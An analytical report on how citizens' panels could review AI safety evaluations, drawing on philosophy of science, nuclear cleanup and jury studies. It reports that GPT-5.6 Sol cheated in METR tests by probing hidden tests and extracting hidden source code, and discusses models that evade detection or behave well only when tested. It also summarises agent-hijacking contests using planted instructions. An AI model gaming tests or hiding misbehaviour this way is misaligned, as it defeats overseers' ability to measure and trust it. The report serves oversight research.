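On this view, the hunters need assurance more than they need a ruler who forces them to stay. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all the parties find credible. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide some of the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. To fill this gap, Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments.

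An assembly acting as this kind of witness could do much of its work with the methods that Goldman and Anderson describe. Its members could hear evaluators from several countries, find out whether each got the access it had been promised, and report where the evaluators disagreed or whether a company had changed a threshold halfway through. The members could not look inside a model themselves, so if all the evaluators had missed something, the assembly would endorse their mistake.

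The proposal also assumes that people chosen by lot would be credible in both Washington and Beijing. Random selection makes it hard for a government to choose sympathetic members. But someone would still have to run the lottery, host the meetings, pay for them and find the specialists, and participants from some countries might not feel free to contradict their own government. A rival government that distrusts American evaluators may also distrust an assembly that relies on them.

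Some supporters of citizens' assemblies on AI would not use them for technical review. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* considers them exceptionally well suited to judging values and acceptable risk. Tang had earlier joined a call for public deliberation in as many countries as possible, ideally with local referendums, leading up to a global citizens' assembly. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* says this would still be the right approach if there were a few years to carry it out, but warns that there may not be.

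## Whether facts and values can be separated in an AI evaluation

Citizens can set limits and leave the testing to specialists if specialists can report plain facts. Laypeople would then need to look inside an evaluation only to catch mistakes. But if testing itself requires value judgements, the citizens' limit alone does not determine the result. Two evaluators could apply the same limit to the same model and reach opposite verdicts without either making an error.

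Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether facts and values can be separated. Their examples come from medicine, factories and toxicology, but the argument applies fairly directly to AI. Two AI evaluations from 2026 give some idea of how far it holds.

### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) gives the classic argument that accepting a scientific hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argues that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A chemist should require much stronger evidence to declare that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than an inspector needs to pass a batch of belt buckles. Rudner also wondered how sure the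 Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the question in those terms.

The choice is easiest to see in statistics. A researcher who tests at the usual 5 per cent level accepts a one in 20 chance of reporting an effect when none exists. A stricter level reduces false alarms, but the researcher will miss more real effects unless the experiment is larger or better. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

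### Reporting probabilities instead

Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) uses Rudner's argument to conclude that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept it, and let whoever has to act on it decide whether that is enough. In his example, a doctor wants to inoculate children with a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus, and a vet wants to inoculate pet monkeys with the same batch. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" can't suit them both, but they can both use the same estimate of how probable it is that the batch is safe.

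An AI evaluation can inform several decisions. A developer may use it to decide on a public release, and a hospital may use it to decide whether to let its own researchers use the model. On Jeffrey's view, the evaluator would give both the same probability that the model is dangerous.

A short calculation shows how they could use it. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and D the loss from holding back a safe one, such as delayed medical research. Releasing the model has an expected loss of pL, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − p)D. It is better to hold the model back when pL is greater than (1 − p)D, which is the same as:

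p > D ÷ (D + L)

Suppose two groups of citizens agree on every fact about a model, including the evaluators' estimate that it has a 4 per cent probability of being dangerous. The first group thinks that releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one (L = 99D), so it would release a model only if the probability of danger were below 1 per cent. The second group thinks it is nine times as bad (L = 9D), so its limit is 10 per cent. The first group holds the model back, because release has an expected loss of 3.96D and waiting only 0.96D. The second group releases it, because for them release has an expected loss of 0.36D and waiting 0.96D.

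Here the division of labour works as its supporters hope. Citizens supply the ratio of L to D, specialists supply p, and neither needs the other's skills. But the decision depends on p as much as on the ratio. If another respectable analysis of the same tests gave 0.5 per cent, both groups would release the model, and if a third gave 12 per cent, both would hold it back. In either case, the specialists who chose the method would in effect have made the decision.

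### Choices inside the estimate

Rudner anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4 per cent, and so has still had to decide that the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replied that she needn't accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that these difficulties might be fatal to it.

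Heather Douglas makes Rudner's answer concrete in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists already risk error when they choose a method, classify what they see and interpret it. The people who use their findings never hear of many of these choices, so they cannot weigh the risks for themselves.

Douglas's main case is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They dosed female rats for two years and examined their livers for tumours, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Other pathologists later reread the same slides, and the published version of Douglas's paper tabulates the counts. The original reading found tumours in 20 of the 50 rats on the middle dose. A 1980 reading for the US Environmental Protection Agency found them in 27, and a 1990 reading requested by the paper industry found them in 9. The seven pathologists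 who made the 1990 reading couldn't agree on how to classify the growths and resorted to voting.

If a pathologist calls doubtful growths harmless, people may be left exposed to a poison, but calling them tumours may burden industry needlessly. Examining the slides can't determine which error is worse. The choice had consequences, since Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

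Even so, all three readings showed a statistically significant increase in tumours at this dose. The pathologists who found fewer tumours in the dosed rats also found fewer in the undosed ones. Subtracting the undosed rate leaves an increase of about 30 percentage points in the original reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. How the pathologists classified the doubtful growths therefore affected the size of the increase, but not whether it was significant.

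Douglas also limits her argument. Values have little role when a scientist has almost no doubt about a result, or when an error would affect nobody outside the field. Wanting a claim to be true is also never a reason to believe it. Values can help scientists decide which errors to risk, but the evidence still has to support the claim.

Other philosophers have asked when scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that they can when their choices of method add little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the probabilities they report. It argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. Parker (2014), in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, accepts that social values have some influence on climate probabilities but thinks that a leading version of the argument exaggerates that influence.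 Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results.

AI evaluators are further from Jeffrey's ideal than climate scientists. They seldom report a probability of harm, because developers mostly set their thresholds by a model's abilities (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers also leave a safety buffer, measured in computing power or months, and pick a test result that is supposed to mean the model is still that far from the threshold. When developers choose the size of the buffer, they decide whether to risk acting too early or too late.

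*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) bases misuse thresholds on expected harm, much as the calculation above does. However, it lists a key input as missing for biological risk, namely experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, one scoring choice changed the result enormously. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated under the same test set-up. In one task it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

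METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Suppose citizens had decided that a model needs extra safeguards once its time horizon passes 60 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would stay below that limit if cheating were scored as failure, even at the top of the confidence interval. Its best estimate would be above the limit under either of the other scoring rules.

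The right rule depends partly on what someone wants to know. A business that wants reliable software would count a cheated task as a failure, because it didn't get what it asked for. Someone worried about cyberattacks might count it as a success, because getting at hidden files is one of the skills they fear. But a model that finds the answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it could do the task without one. Of the three rules, METR's usual one makes the model look least capable. If that rule is wrong, it underestimates the model, which is the error a safety evaluator should fear most.

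Fixing the scoring rule beforehand doesn't remove the problem. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to agree on capability thresholds while they design a test, so that they don't debate them during it, and the same advice makes sense for scoring rules. METR had a standard rule but still concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated didn't help, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

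METR published all three results and left readers to choose between them, much as Jeffrey would want. But it also said it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research or had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A lay reviewer could question the scores because OpenAI, the company under review, supplied them. A lay reviewer could also question the reliance on the trend, which works well for an ordinary model but badly for one that breaks the trend, the kind an evaluator most needs to detect.

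METR's reading of the misbehaviour is also open to argument. It was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported cheating and concealment, because this suggests that the company would notice worse tendencies too. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Both inferences are reasonable, but a reviewer with no technical training could ask what result would clearly count as good news, or how METR would tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says that a traditional test before release can't settle this and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

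### A trial that found "no significant difference"

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) raises the issue in a more familiar kind of experiment, a randomized trial. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a non-pathogenic virus. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off.

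Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This was the main result, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

But so few people finished that the trial provides little evidence about whether AI helps. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent with the internet and 40 per cent with AI. At the rates they saw, they estimate that they had a 64 per cent chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. If AI made no difference, the chance of a false alarm was at most 5 per cent.

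This imbalance suits someone who fears false alarms far more than missed dangers, whereas the citizens who set L at 99D fear missed dangers far more. Hong and colleagues didn't intend the imbalance, since they had planned for only a 10 per cent chance of missing the effect they expected. But a developer who treated "no significant difference" as grounds for release would be accepting it.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which comes closer to what Jeffrey recommends. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability that it helps at all at 85.5 per cent. "No significant difference" and "probably some help" are both fair descriptions of this trial, but if a system card printed only one of them, readers' impressions would depend heavily on which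 it was.

The combined estimate also depends on choices, such as how much to assume the five tasks have in common. The researchers tried other statistical models and got broadly similar overall estimates, so these choices seem to have mattered little here. This fits Parker's warning against exaggerating their influence.

The choice of which participants to count mattered more. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (P = 0.025).

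After the trial, the researchers also lowered the passing standard for one core task. They cut the amount of virus a participant had to produce to a fifth of the original figure because they had supplied only small volumes of the necessary DNA. They did this before they knew who had used AI, which guards against the suspicion that they chose the new standard to favor one group. A reviewer could still ask how many people would have passed under the old standard.

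Hong and colleagues call the average benefit "likely modest". A 1.42-fold improvement would be modest in a biology course, but whether it is modest in weapon-making depends on how many people would try and how many others might die, which the trial did not investigate. The researchers caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### What a lay reviewer could contest

Most of the disputed choices in these two evaluations have one part that anyone could argue about and another that takes technical training.

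| Choice | Open to a lay reviewer | Needs statistics or engineering |
|---|---|---|
| How METR scored cheating | Does the danger lie in what the model can do by fair means, or by any means? | Finding the cheating in the records of the runs |
| How METR worded the tasks | Did the instructions make the rules clear? | Measuring how much the wording changes the rate of cheating |
| What METR concluded | Are OpenAI's scores and a past trend enough to reassure? | Judging whether those scores measure the right ability |
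| The 5 per cent test used by Hong and colleagues | Is a missed danger worse than a false alarm? | Calculating how often the trial would miss a real effect |
| The combined estimate of Hong and colleagues | Does an improvement of 1.42 times deserve the word "modest"? | Deciding whether the five tasks can share one model |
| The participants of Hong and colleagues | Do paid novices behave like someone determined to do harm? | Allowing for people who dropped out |

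The lay questions often depend on the technical work. Few people without statistical training could have worked out the 36 per cent figure, but once Hong and colleagues had published it, anyone could see why it mattered. Specialists could help by repeating an analysis under each defensible choice and reporting which choices change the conclusion. If none does, as with the increase in tumours at the middle dose of dioxin, reviewers don't need to debate them. If one does, as a 60-hour limit would for GPT-5.6 Sol, someone has to decide which error to risk.

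It doesn't follow that a lay reviewer should make the decision. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they were making, which they could do without the public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* already advises erring on the side of safety when data are scarce, but it is harder to say how far to err. Jeffrey discusses an extreme version, the minimax rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thought it too pessimistic as a general policy but sensible in some situations, and pointed out that there was no account of which ones.

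A few years after her dioxin paper, Douglas took up public participation in technical decisions in *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005). Mattarollo explains in *La integración entre ciencia, opinión pública y democracia* that once moral and social values have a legitimate place in science, people have to ask which values and whose, and that Douglas answers with a model that combines expert analysis with public deliberation.

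Citizens could do part of this in advance by stating their limit and how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. That would have helped in the biology trial, where researchers can calculate both kinds of error before they start. It would have helped less with GPT-5.6 Sol, because nobody knew before the test how often the model would cheat or how much the cheating would affect the result. When a choice like this comes up during an evaluation, the specialists must either make it for the public or show it to someone outside before publishing a conclusion.

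## Whether lay reviewers find faults that matter

Showing outsiders a disputed choice helps only if they can recognise a bad one. In the best-known successes, from nuclear cleanup and nuclear waste, lay reviewers had help from hired analysts or dissenting witnesses. In experiments, people who read about a flawed study without such help missed most of the flaws. The closest evidence for AI comes from public contests to make models misbehave, and from experiments in which people judge between AI systems arguing for opposite answers.

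### Plutonium in the soil at Rocky Flats

From 1952 to 1989, a factory at Rocky Flats, 16 miles from downtown Denver, made plutonium parts for American nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy then had to decide how much plutonium could stay in the ground. In October 1996, the department and its regulators adopted an interim limit of 651 picocuries (a very small unit of radioactivity) per gram of soil. LeRoy Moore, a local peace campaigner who took part in much of what followed, puts the average background level at 0.038 in *Migration of Plutonium in the Soil at Rocky Flats* (1998). He adds that the 651 limit assumed the soil also contained some americium, and that the rules allowed 1,429 picocuries if plutonium was the only contaminant.

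A soil limit depends on the radiation dose a person may receive in a year and on a calculation of how much plutonium in the soil would produce that dose. Local governments, campaign groups and the site's Citizens Advisory Board wanted both reviewed independently. The department agreed only to a review of the calculation. Citizens could check the technical work but had no say in how much risk was acceptable, the reverse of what supporters of citizen-set limits propose.

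A mixed panel began overseeing the review in January 1998. The Citizens Advisory Board chose RAC, a risk assessment company, to redo the calculation. According to RAC's *Rocky Flats Soil Action Level Project*, the panel included technical specialists and people with no technical experience, many of whom knew the site's problems well. Over 18 months, RAC and the panel worked through seven scenarios for the people who might use the land. They considered what a fire would do after the cleanup. They also considered how long fences and legal restrictions could be relied on to keep people away, which is a question people can raise without knowing physics.

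Sources differ on the limit RAC recommended. RAC's own web page gives 10 picocuries per gram, but Moore (2005), in *The bait-and-switch cleanup*, and IEER's *Setting Cleanup Standards to Protect Future Generations* both give 35. The figure of 35 is probably right, because IEER, a research institute, wanted a limit of 10 or lower itself and would have had good reason to mention it if RAC had recommended the same.

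That is 95 per cent below the interim limit. The review did not change the permitted dose, so the drop presumably came from the scenarios and the model. If RAC was right, the original calculation had allowed nearly 19 times as much plutonium as the department's own exposure standard should have permitted.

In 2003, the department and its regulators adopted a limit of 50 picocuries for the top three feet of soil. RAC says its recommendations became the basis for the cleanup, but the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats Closure Legacy* (2006) gives different reasons. The old limit of 651 corresponded to one extra cancer for every 10,000 people who used the site as open space. By 2003, Congress had made the land a wildlife refuge, so the agencies calculated the limit for a refuge worker and allowed one extra cancer in 100,000. This gave 116, which they lowered to 50 to allow for other radioactive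 materials and for plutonium that might spread as soil eroded.

If cancer risk rises in proportion to contamination, the agencies' 2003 calculation would have allowed about 1,160 picocuries at the old level of risk. The official limit therefore fell mostly because the agencies accepted much less risk. The citizens had been refused a review of the acceptable dose, but they may have influenced how much risk the agencies would accept more than they influenced the agencies' calculations.

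Moore thinks the new plan was a bad deal for the public. His 2005 article reports that it allowed 1,000 picocuries between three and six feet down, and set no limit below that. The department had fixed the budget in advance, and he argues that it offset the cost of a cleaner surface by leaving more plutonium underground. A public focus group on the cleanup had met for a year before an official revealed the spending cap. Eighty-six per cent of the people and organisations that commented on the revised plan rejected it.

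Residents and campaigners noticed something was wrong, and according to the department, it reopened the limits because of their concerns about its exposure assumptions. RAC then supplied the new number. The lay members kept asking about fires and fences and chose an analyst who answered to them, but they did not find the error by checking the equations.

Iggy Litaor, a contract scientist at the site, raised another challenge when he measured plutonium moving through the soil in the heavy rains of 1995. Most experts thought it did not move. The main contractor soon ended his contract, and a review it commissioned then faulted him for neglecting the plutonium's chemical form. He replied that this was irrelevant to what his instruments had recorded. According to Moore's 1998 paper, the oversight panel learned that the official study of the question would take years, too long for the panel to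 use the results. Although the lay panel could see that this evidence was missing, it could not produce the evidence itself.

### The nuclear waste jury in South Australia

In 2016, the government of South Australia asked a citizens' jury about a plan to import and store other countries' nuclear waste for money. Green, who opposed the plan, reports in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* that the jury had 350 members and that the plan covered 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste. A state royal commission had already recommended pursuing the idea, relying on a commercial model by consultants.

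The jury heard more than 100 witnesses, including economists and people from the industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*. On 6 November, two-thirds of its members rejected the plan "under any circumstances", while the other third would have pursued it on certain conditions. The jury gave three reasons: it did not have enough information to say yes, Aboriginal people had not consented, and it had no confidence in the economic case.

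One of the jury's economic objections was to the claim that the state would profit from being first in the market. InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016) quotes the jury's reply that MySpace was also a trailblazer, and Facebook overtook it. The example is a fair reason to doubt that the first company in a market always wins, but it applies less well to nuclear waste, since a country that has shipped its spent fuel to Australia can't switch to a rival as easily as a MySpace user could.

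Specialists also examined the model. Nuclear Economics Consulting Group wrote its *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016) for a committee of the state parliament and dated it 11 November, five days after the jury voted. Opponents of the plan, in an article reposted on the activist site linksunten, quote the consultants as finding "little support or justification" for the assumption that the project would capture half of the available market. This assumption matters because much of the cost of a waste store doesn't depend on how much waste arrives. For example, if half the market brought in $100 billion and the state had to spend $70 billion regardless of sales, a quarter of the market would bring in $50 billion and leave the state with a loss of $20 billion.

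The report came out after the jury's verdict, so its criticism gives the jury's doubts some independent support. But economists among the witnesses may well have raised the weaknesses first, in which case the jury contributed by recognizing which witnesses were right. It is also hard to tell how much the economics influenced the vote, because a juror who opposed nuclear waste on principle would have distrusted the model whether or not it was sound.

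### What Oregon's voter statements can show

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, a model for Britain's People's Panel on AI, produces a page of factual claims written by voters, which is easier to check. The voters deliberate for four days, and their statement appears in the official voters' pamphlet, according to *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a presentation held by the state legislature. The statements in the Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021) record how many members support a finding, for example 19 out of 24.

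Three researchers attended the first two reviews in August 2010, one of which was about mandatory minimum prison sentences. Communication Currents reports that they judged the panels partly on analytic rigour, including whether members identified and discussed the important information. Other research found that the reviews made voters' beliefs about ballot measures more accurate by teaching them important facts, which would have been unlikely if the panels' statements had been full of mistakes.

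An accurate statement doesn't show that a panel is good at finding errors, though. Twenty-four cautious people can write an accurate page by leaving out every claim the two campaigns dispute. The campaigns may also have found errors for the panel, since each side has a strong motive to point out the other's mistakes. To learn how many errors a panel misses, researchers have to know where the errors are.

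### Mock jurors and flawed studies

Psychologists who study juries have run experiments of this kind, with flaws they planted themselves. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* (2009), Bradley McAuliff, Margaret Kovera and Gabriel Nunez gave people eligible for jury service a written account of a fictional child abuse trial. An expert for the defence described his own study of witnesses' memory and how easily others can influence it. The psychologists wrote four versions of that study:

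- The sound version had no deliberate flaw.
- The version without a control group had nobody with whom to compare the people tested.
- The confounded version had a second difference between the groups that could also explain the result.
- The biased version let the experimenter's expectations influence the result.

The readers rated the sound study above the one without a control group, but not reliably above the confounded or the biased one. None of the flaws affected how credible they found the child or how well they thought the police had conducted the interview.

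The same flaws could occur in an AI evaluation. Hong and colleagues ran a biology trial that compared people using AI with people using only the internet. A similar trial would lack a control if it left out the internet-only group. Giving the AI group more laboratory time would introduce a confound, and results could be biased if the technician judging doubtful samples knew who had used AI. If lay reviewers of AI evaluations resembled these readers, they might ask how people without the model did but overlook the extra laboratory time.

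These readers had no opposing expert, which is the main help a citizens' panel would get. In 2008, Lora Levett and Kovera tested whether one helps, again giving mock jurors a written trial in which the quality of a defence expert's study varied. Some jurors also read testimony from an opposing expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the study's methods. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general but no better at telling the sound study from the flawed one.

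If a critic's testimony makes people equally doubtful of good and bad work, panels that rely on disagreement between experts have a serious problem, because a developer could discredit an unwelcome evaluation just by hiring a critic. Unlike members of a panel, however, the jurors in the experiment read alone and could not question the critic. A panel might do better, though that is not safe to assume.

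A study by Valerie Hans and colleagues is more encouraging about comprehension. They showed 480 members of a jury pool a videotaped mock trial with testimony on mitochondrial DNA, which is weaker evidence of a person's identity than ordinary DNA. The jurors understood the testimony moderately well, and those with more schooling in mathematics and science did better. These results fit Hardwig's warning that someone may understand a study without being able to judge it.

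### What public red-teaming finds

Members of the public have been quite good at red-teaming AI models, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. The largest early event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. Many were hackers, but the organisers had also invited community college students. One student, Kennedy Mays, got a model to agree that nine plus ten is 21 by telling it this was an inside joke between them.

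Later contests tested AI agents, which can act for a user. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan and its partners reported on a public competition against 22 agents. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts to hijack an agent by planting instructions in what it read, and more than 60,000 made one break its rules. That is only about one attempt in 30, but a single success may be enough for an attacker. The entrants chose to take part and many were skilled at this kind of attack, so the contest is little evidence of what a group drawn by lot could do.

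People with no training in AI can also find faults in a model's answers because they know the subject, much as the Cumbrian farmers knew about sheep. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Project brought together election officials and other specialists to question five leading models about voting. They judged about half of the answers inaccurate.

Finding a fault in a model is different from finding one in an evaluation. Anyone can confirm that an attack on a model succeeded by reading the dangerous or absurd answer. The attacker does not need to understand why it worked, and can try 100 times and keep the one success. A reviewer of the trial by Hong and colleagues cannot point to such an answer, because the trial's main weakness shows up only in a statistical calculation. An unsuccessful attack also proves little, whereas a reviewer has to reach a judgement even after finding nothing wrong.

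One public contest did produce evidence about a testing method. In Adversarial Nibbler, which began in 2023, volunteers wrote innocent-looking requests that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. The organisers compared people's ratings of the images with the labels that automatic safety filters gave them. Of the images that people considered harmful, the filters had marked 14 per cent as safe, so a developer that used those filters to score its safety tests would have missed those images.

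Here, the automatic score was supposed to match ordinary human judgement. The volunteers and raters supplied the examples, and the researchers found the fault by comparing the two sets of labels. A lay panel could ask a developer to run the same comparison on a few hundred of its test results. This would work for insults or violent pictures, but not for laboratory instructions, because most people can't tell dangerous instructions from useless ones.

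### Judging between two AI systems

AI researchers have a reason to study how non-experts judge experts, since people may soon have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, a judge who could not have found an error might still recognise it when the other system pointed it out.

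The early experiments gave conflicting results and are now mainly of historical interest, because the debaters were people or much weaker models than today's. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short human-written arguments for opposing answers didn't help readers answer hard questions about a passage. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate about a story that the judge could not read. Judges who heard both sides were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for judges who heard a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in a similar task, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate.

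*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Salman Rahman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the conditions of a citizens' panel because its judges already had opinions. They assessed claims about Covid-19 and climate change, either with two AI systems arguing opposite sides or with just one. Debate made them 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate, and it helped people who started with mainstream scientific views more than sceptics. This suggests that the prior feelings of AI safety panel members about AI companies could limit how much they learn from a good exchange.

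In these experiments, the opposing debater found the fault and the judge recognised it. This is more encouraging than Levett and Kovera's result, perhaps because the task was different. In the story experiments, debaters could quote passages from the text, and the judge could see that the quotations were genuine. The judge's question was also about a fact, such as why a character left home, not about research methods. A panel could reproduce part of this by requiring witnesses to quote from the test records and having someone independent confirm the quotations. This would help the panel establish what a model did in a test, but it wouldn't settle how many tests are enough.

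The experimenters also knew the right answer to every question, so they could count mistakes. In a safety evaluation, perhaps nobody knows the right answer, and the weak point may be in a step that neither witness can find. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020, after running debates with human participants. A dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater, though sure it was wrong, couldn't say where. An evaluator could produce such an argument in good faith by combining dozens of small assumptions about attackers, safeguards and laboratory skill.

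### Sorting the checks on one system card

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 draws several conclusions that a lay panel could examine. One is that the model can't replace an entry-level AI researcher. Most of the company's automated tests could no longer show this, because the model had reached the top of them, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could do the job, even with three more months of work on its tools. The card also concludes that the model has not reached the next threshold for help with biological weapons, and that it misbehaves about as rarely as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

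A reviewer can start with a few plain questions about these claims. Did Anthropic test the version it released, or an earlier one from partway through training? Who did the testing, and who paid them? What result had the company written down beforehand as one that would count as a failure? The answers may not be in the card, but anyone could tell whether they were.

Other checks depend on the claim. The table sorts them by the help a lay reviewer would need.

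| Claim in the system card | Anyone can ask | Needs an adviser | Needs access and specialist skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can't replace an entry-level AI researcher | Why ask only employees? How many would have had to say yes? | Does the wording of the survey match the threshold? | Giving the model real research work and inspecting the result |
| It has not reached the next biological threshold | What would have counted as reaching it? Was there a comparison group? | Were the trials large enough to detect a real increase? | Judging whether the practice tasks resemble the steps in making a weapon |
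| It has reached the top of the company's cyber tests | What evidence remains about how much more it can do? | Which harder tests exist, and why did the company not use them? | Building and running attacks on realistic networks |
| It misbehaves about as rarely as its predecessor | How safe was the predecessor? Did an outside evaluator agree? | Could the way of choosing test conversations hide rare misbehaviour? | Finding out whether the model behaves well only when it recognises a test |

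Some important questions need no training to ask. "Why ask only employees?" points to both a conflict of interest and a small sample. Asking whether an outside evaluator agreed would bring up Apollo's decision not to give a formal assessment of this model. A panel that learned this could reasonably say that the claim about misbehaviour had less outside support than a reader might suppose, but not that the claim was false.

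The mock jurors were best at noticing a missing comparison group, so that check is among the questions anyone can ask. Lay reviewers are safer asking about confounds and trial size with an adviser's help, since people miss these problems on their own and hearing two witnesses argue may not help them much. A panel with money could also commission a new analysis, as the citizens at Rocky Flats did when they had RAC redo the soil calculation. But an analyst hired by an AI panel would often need test records that only the developer has.

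The system card also discloses that Anthropic's staff, working under time pressure, used the model to help fix the software that tested it. A lay reviewer can see why this is worrying and ask whether anyone checked the fixes. But someone would have to read the code and rerun the tests to find out whether the fixes had changed a score.

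## Whether experts dominate lay members, and what reduces it

Lay reviewers often need a specialist to tell them whether a trial was large enough or whether a repair to test software changed a score. That specialist may have run the evaluation or may know the people who did. If the lay reviewers agree with the specialist, a good explanation may have persuaded them, or they may not have felt able to argue.

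Experts dominate a lay member when they determine her conclusion through status, control of information or control of the agenda, rather than through reasons she could assess. Suppose a lay member reads "no significant difference" in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues as proof that AI gave no help. A statistician persuades her otherwise by explaining that so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Suppose instead that the low number of successes worries her from the start, but she drops the point when a senior biologist replies that everyone in the field accepts trials like this one. The second case is domination, but in both cases the record would show a lay member moving to an expert's view.

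Hardwig might defend her second change of mind as well, but a panel whose members just trust the expert isn't checking the evaluation.

### How to tell teaching from pressure

Researchers could separate the two by having experts give some bad answers. Each lay reviewer would raise a doubt about an evaluation. A randomly chosen half would hear an expert give a sound reply, and the rest would hear the same expert give a reply with a planted mistake that an attentive listener could notice. The invented figures below show two possible results.

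| Share of lay reviewers who drop their doubt | After a sound reply | After a flawed reply |
|---|---|---|
| If the reasons persuade them | 60% | 15% |
| If the expert's status persuades them | 60% | 55% |

Sound replies give the same result either way, so an ordinary panel with honest experts can't reveal the difference. A second version could keep the reply the same but have some reviewers hear it from a professor and others read it without a name. Asking reviewers for a private score a week later would show whether they still held the view once the expert had gone.

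Levett and Kovera's mock-jury experiment had a similar structure, and its result suggests that the fact that the opposing expert disagreed influenced jurors more than her reasons did. Studies of working panels have had to rely on cruder evidence.

### What to look for in the record

The easiest way to measure dominance is to count who speaks. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* observes that a few members often dominate research ethics boards because of their authority, expertise or personality. It suggests checking minutes or recordings and regularly asking members whether they feel heard. A lay member's silence is only weak evidence that experts dominate, though, because many of the specialists may be silent too. *The silent majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) noted that nobody had systematically recorded how often members spoke, other than the chair and the reviewers assigned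 to a proposal.

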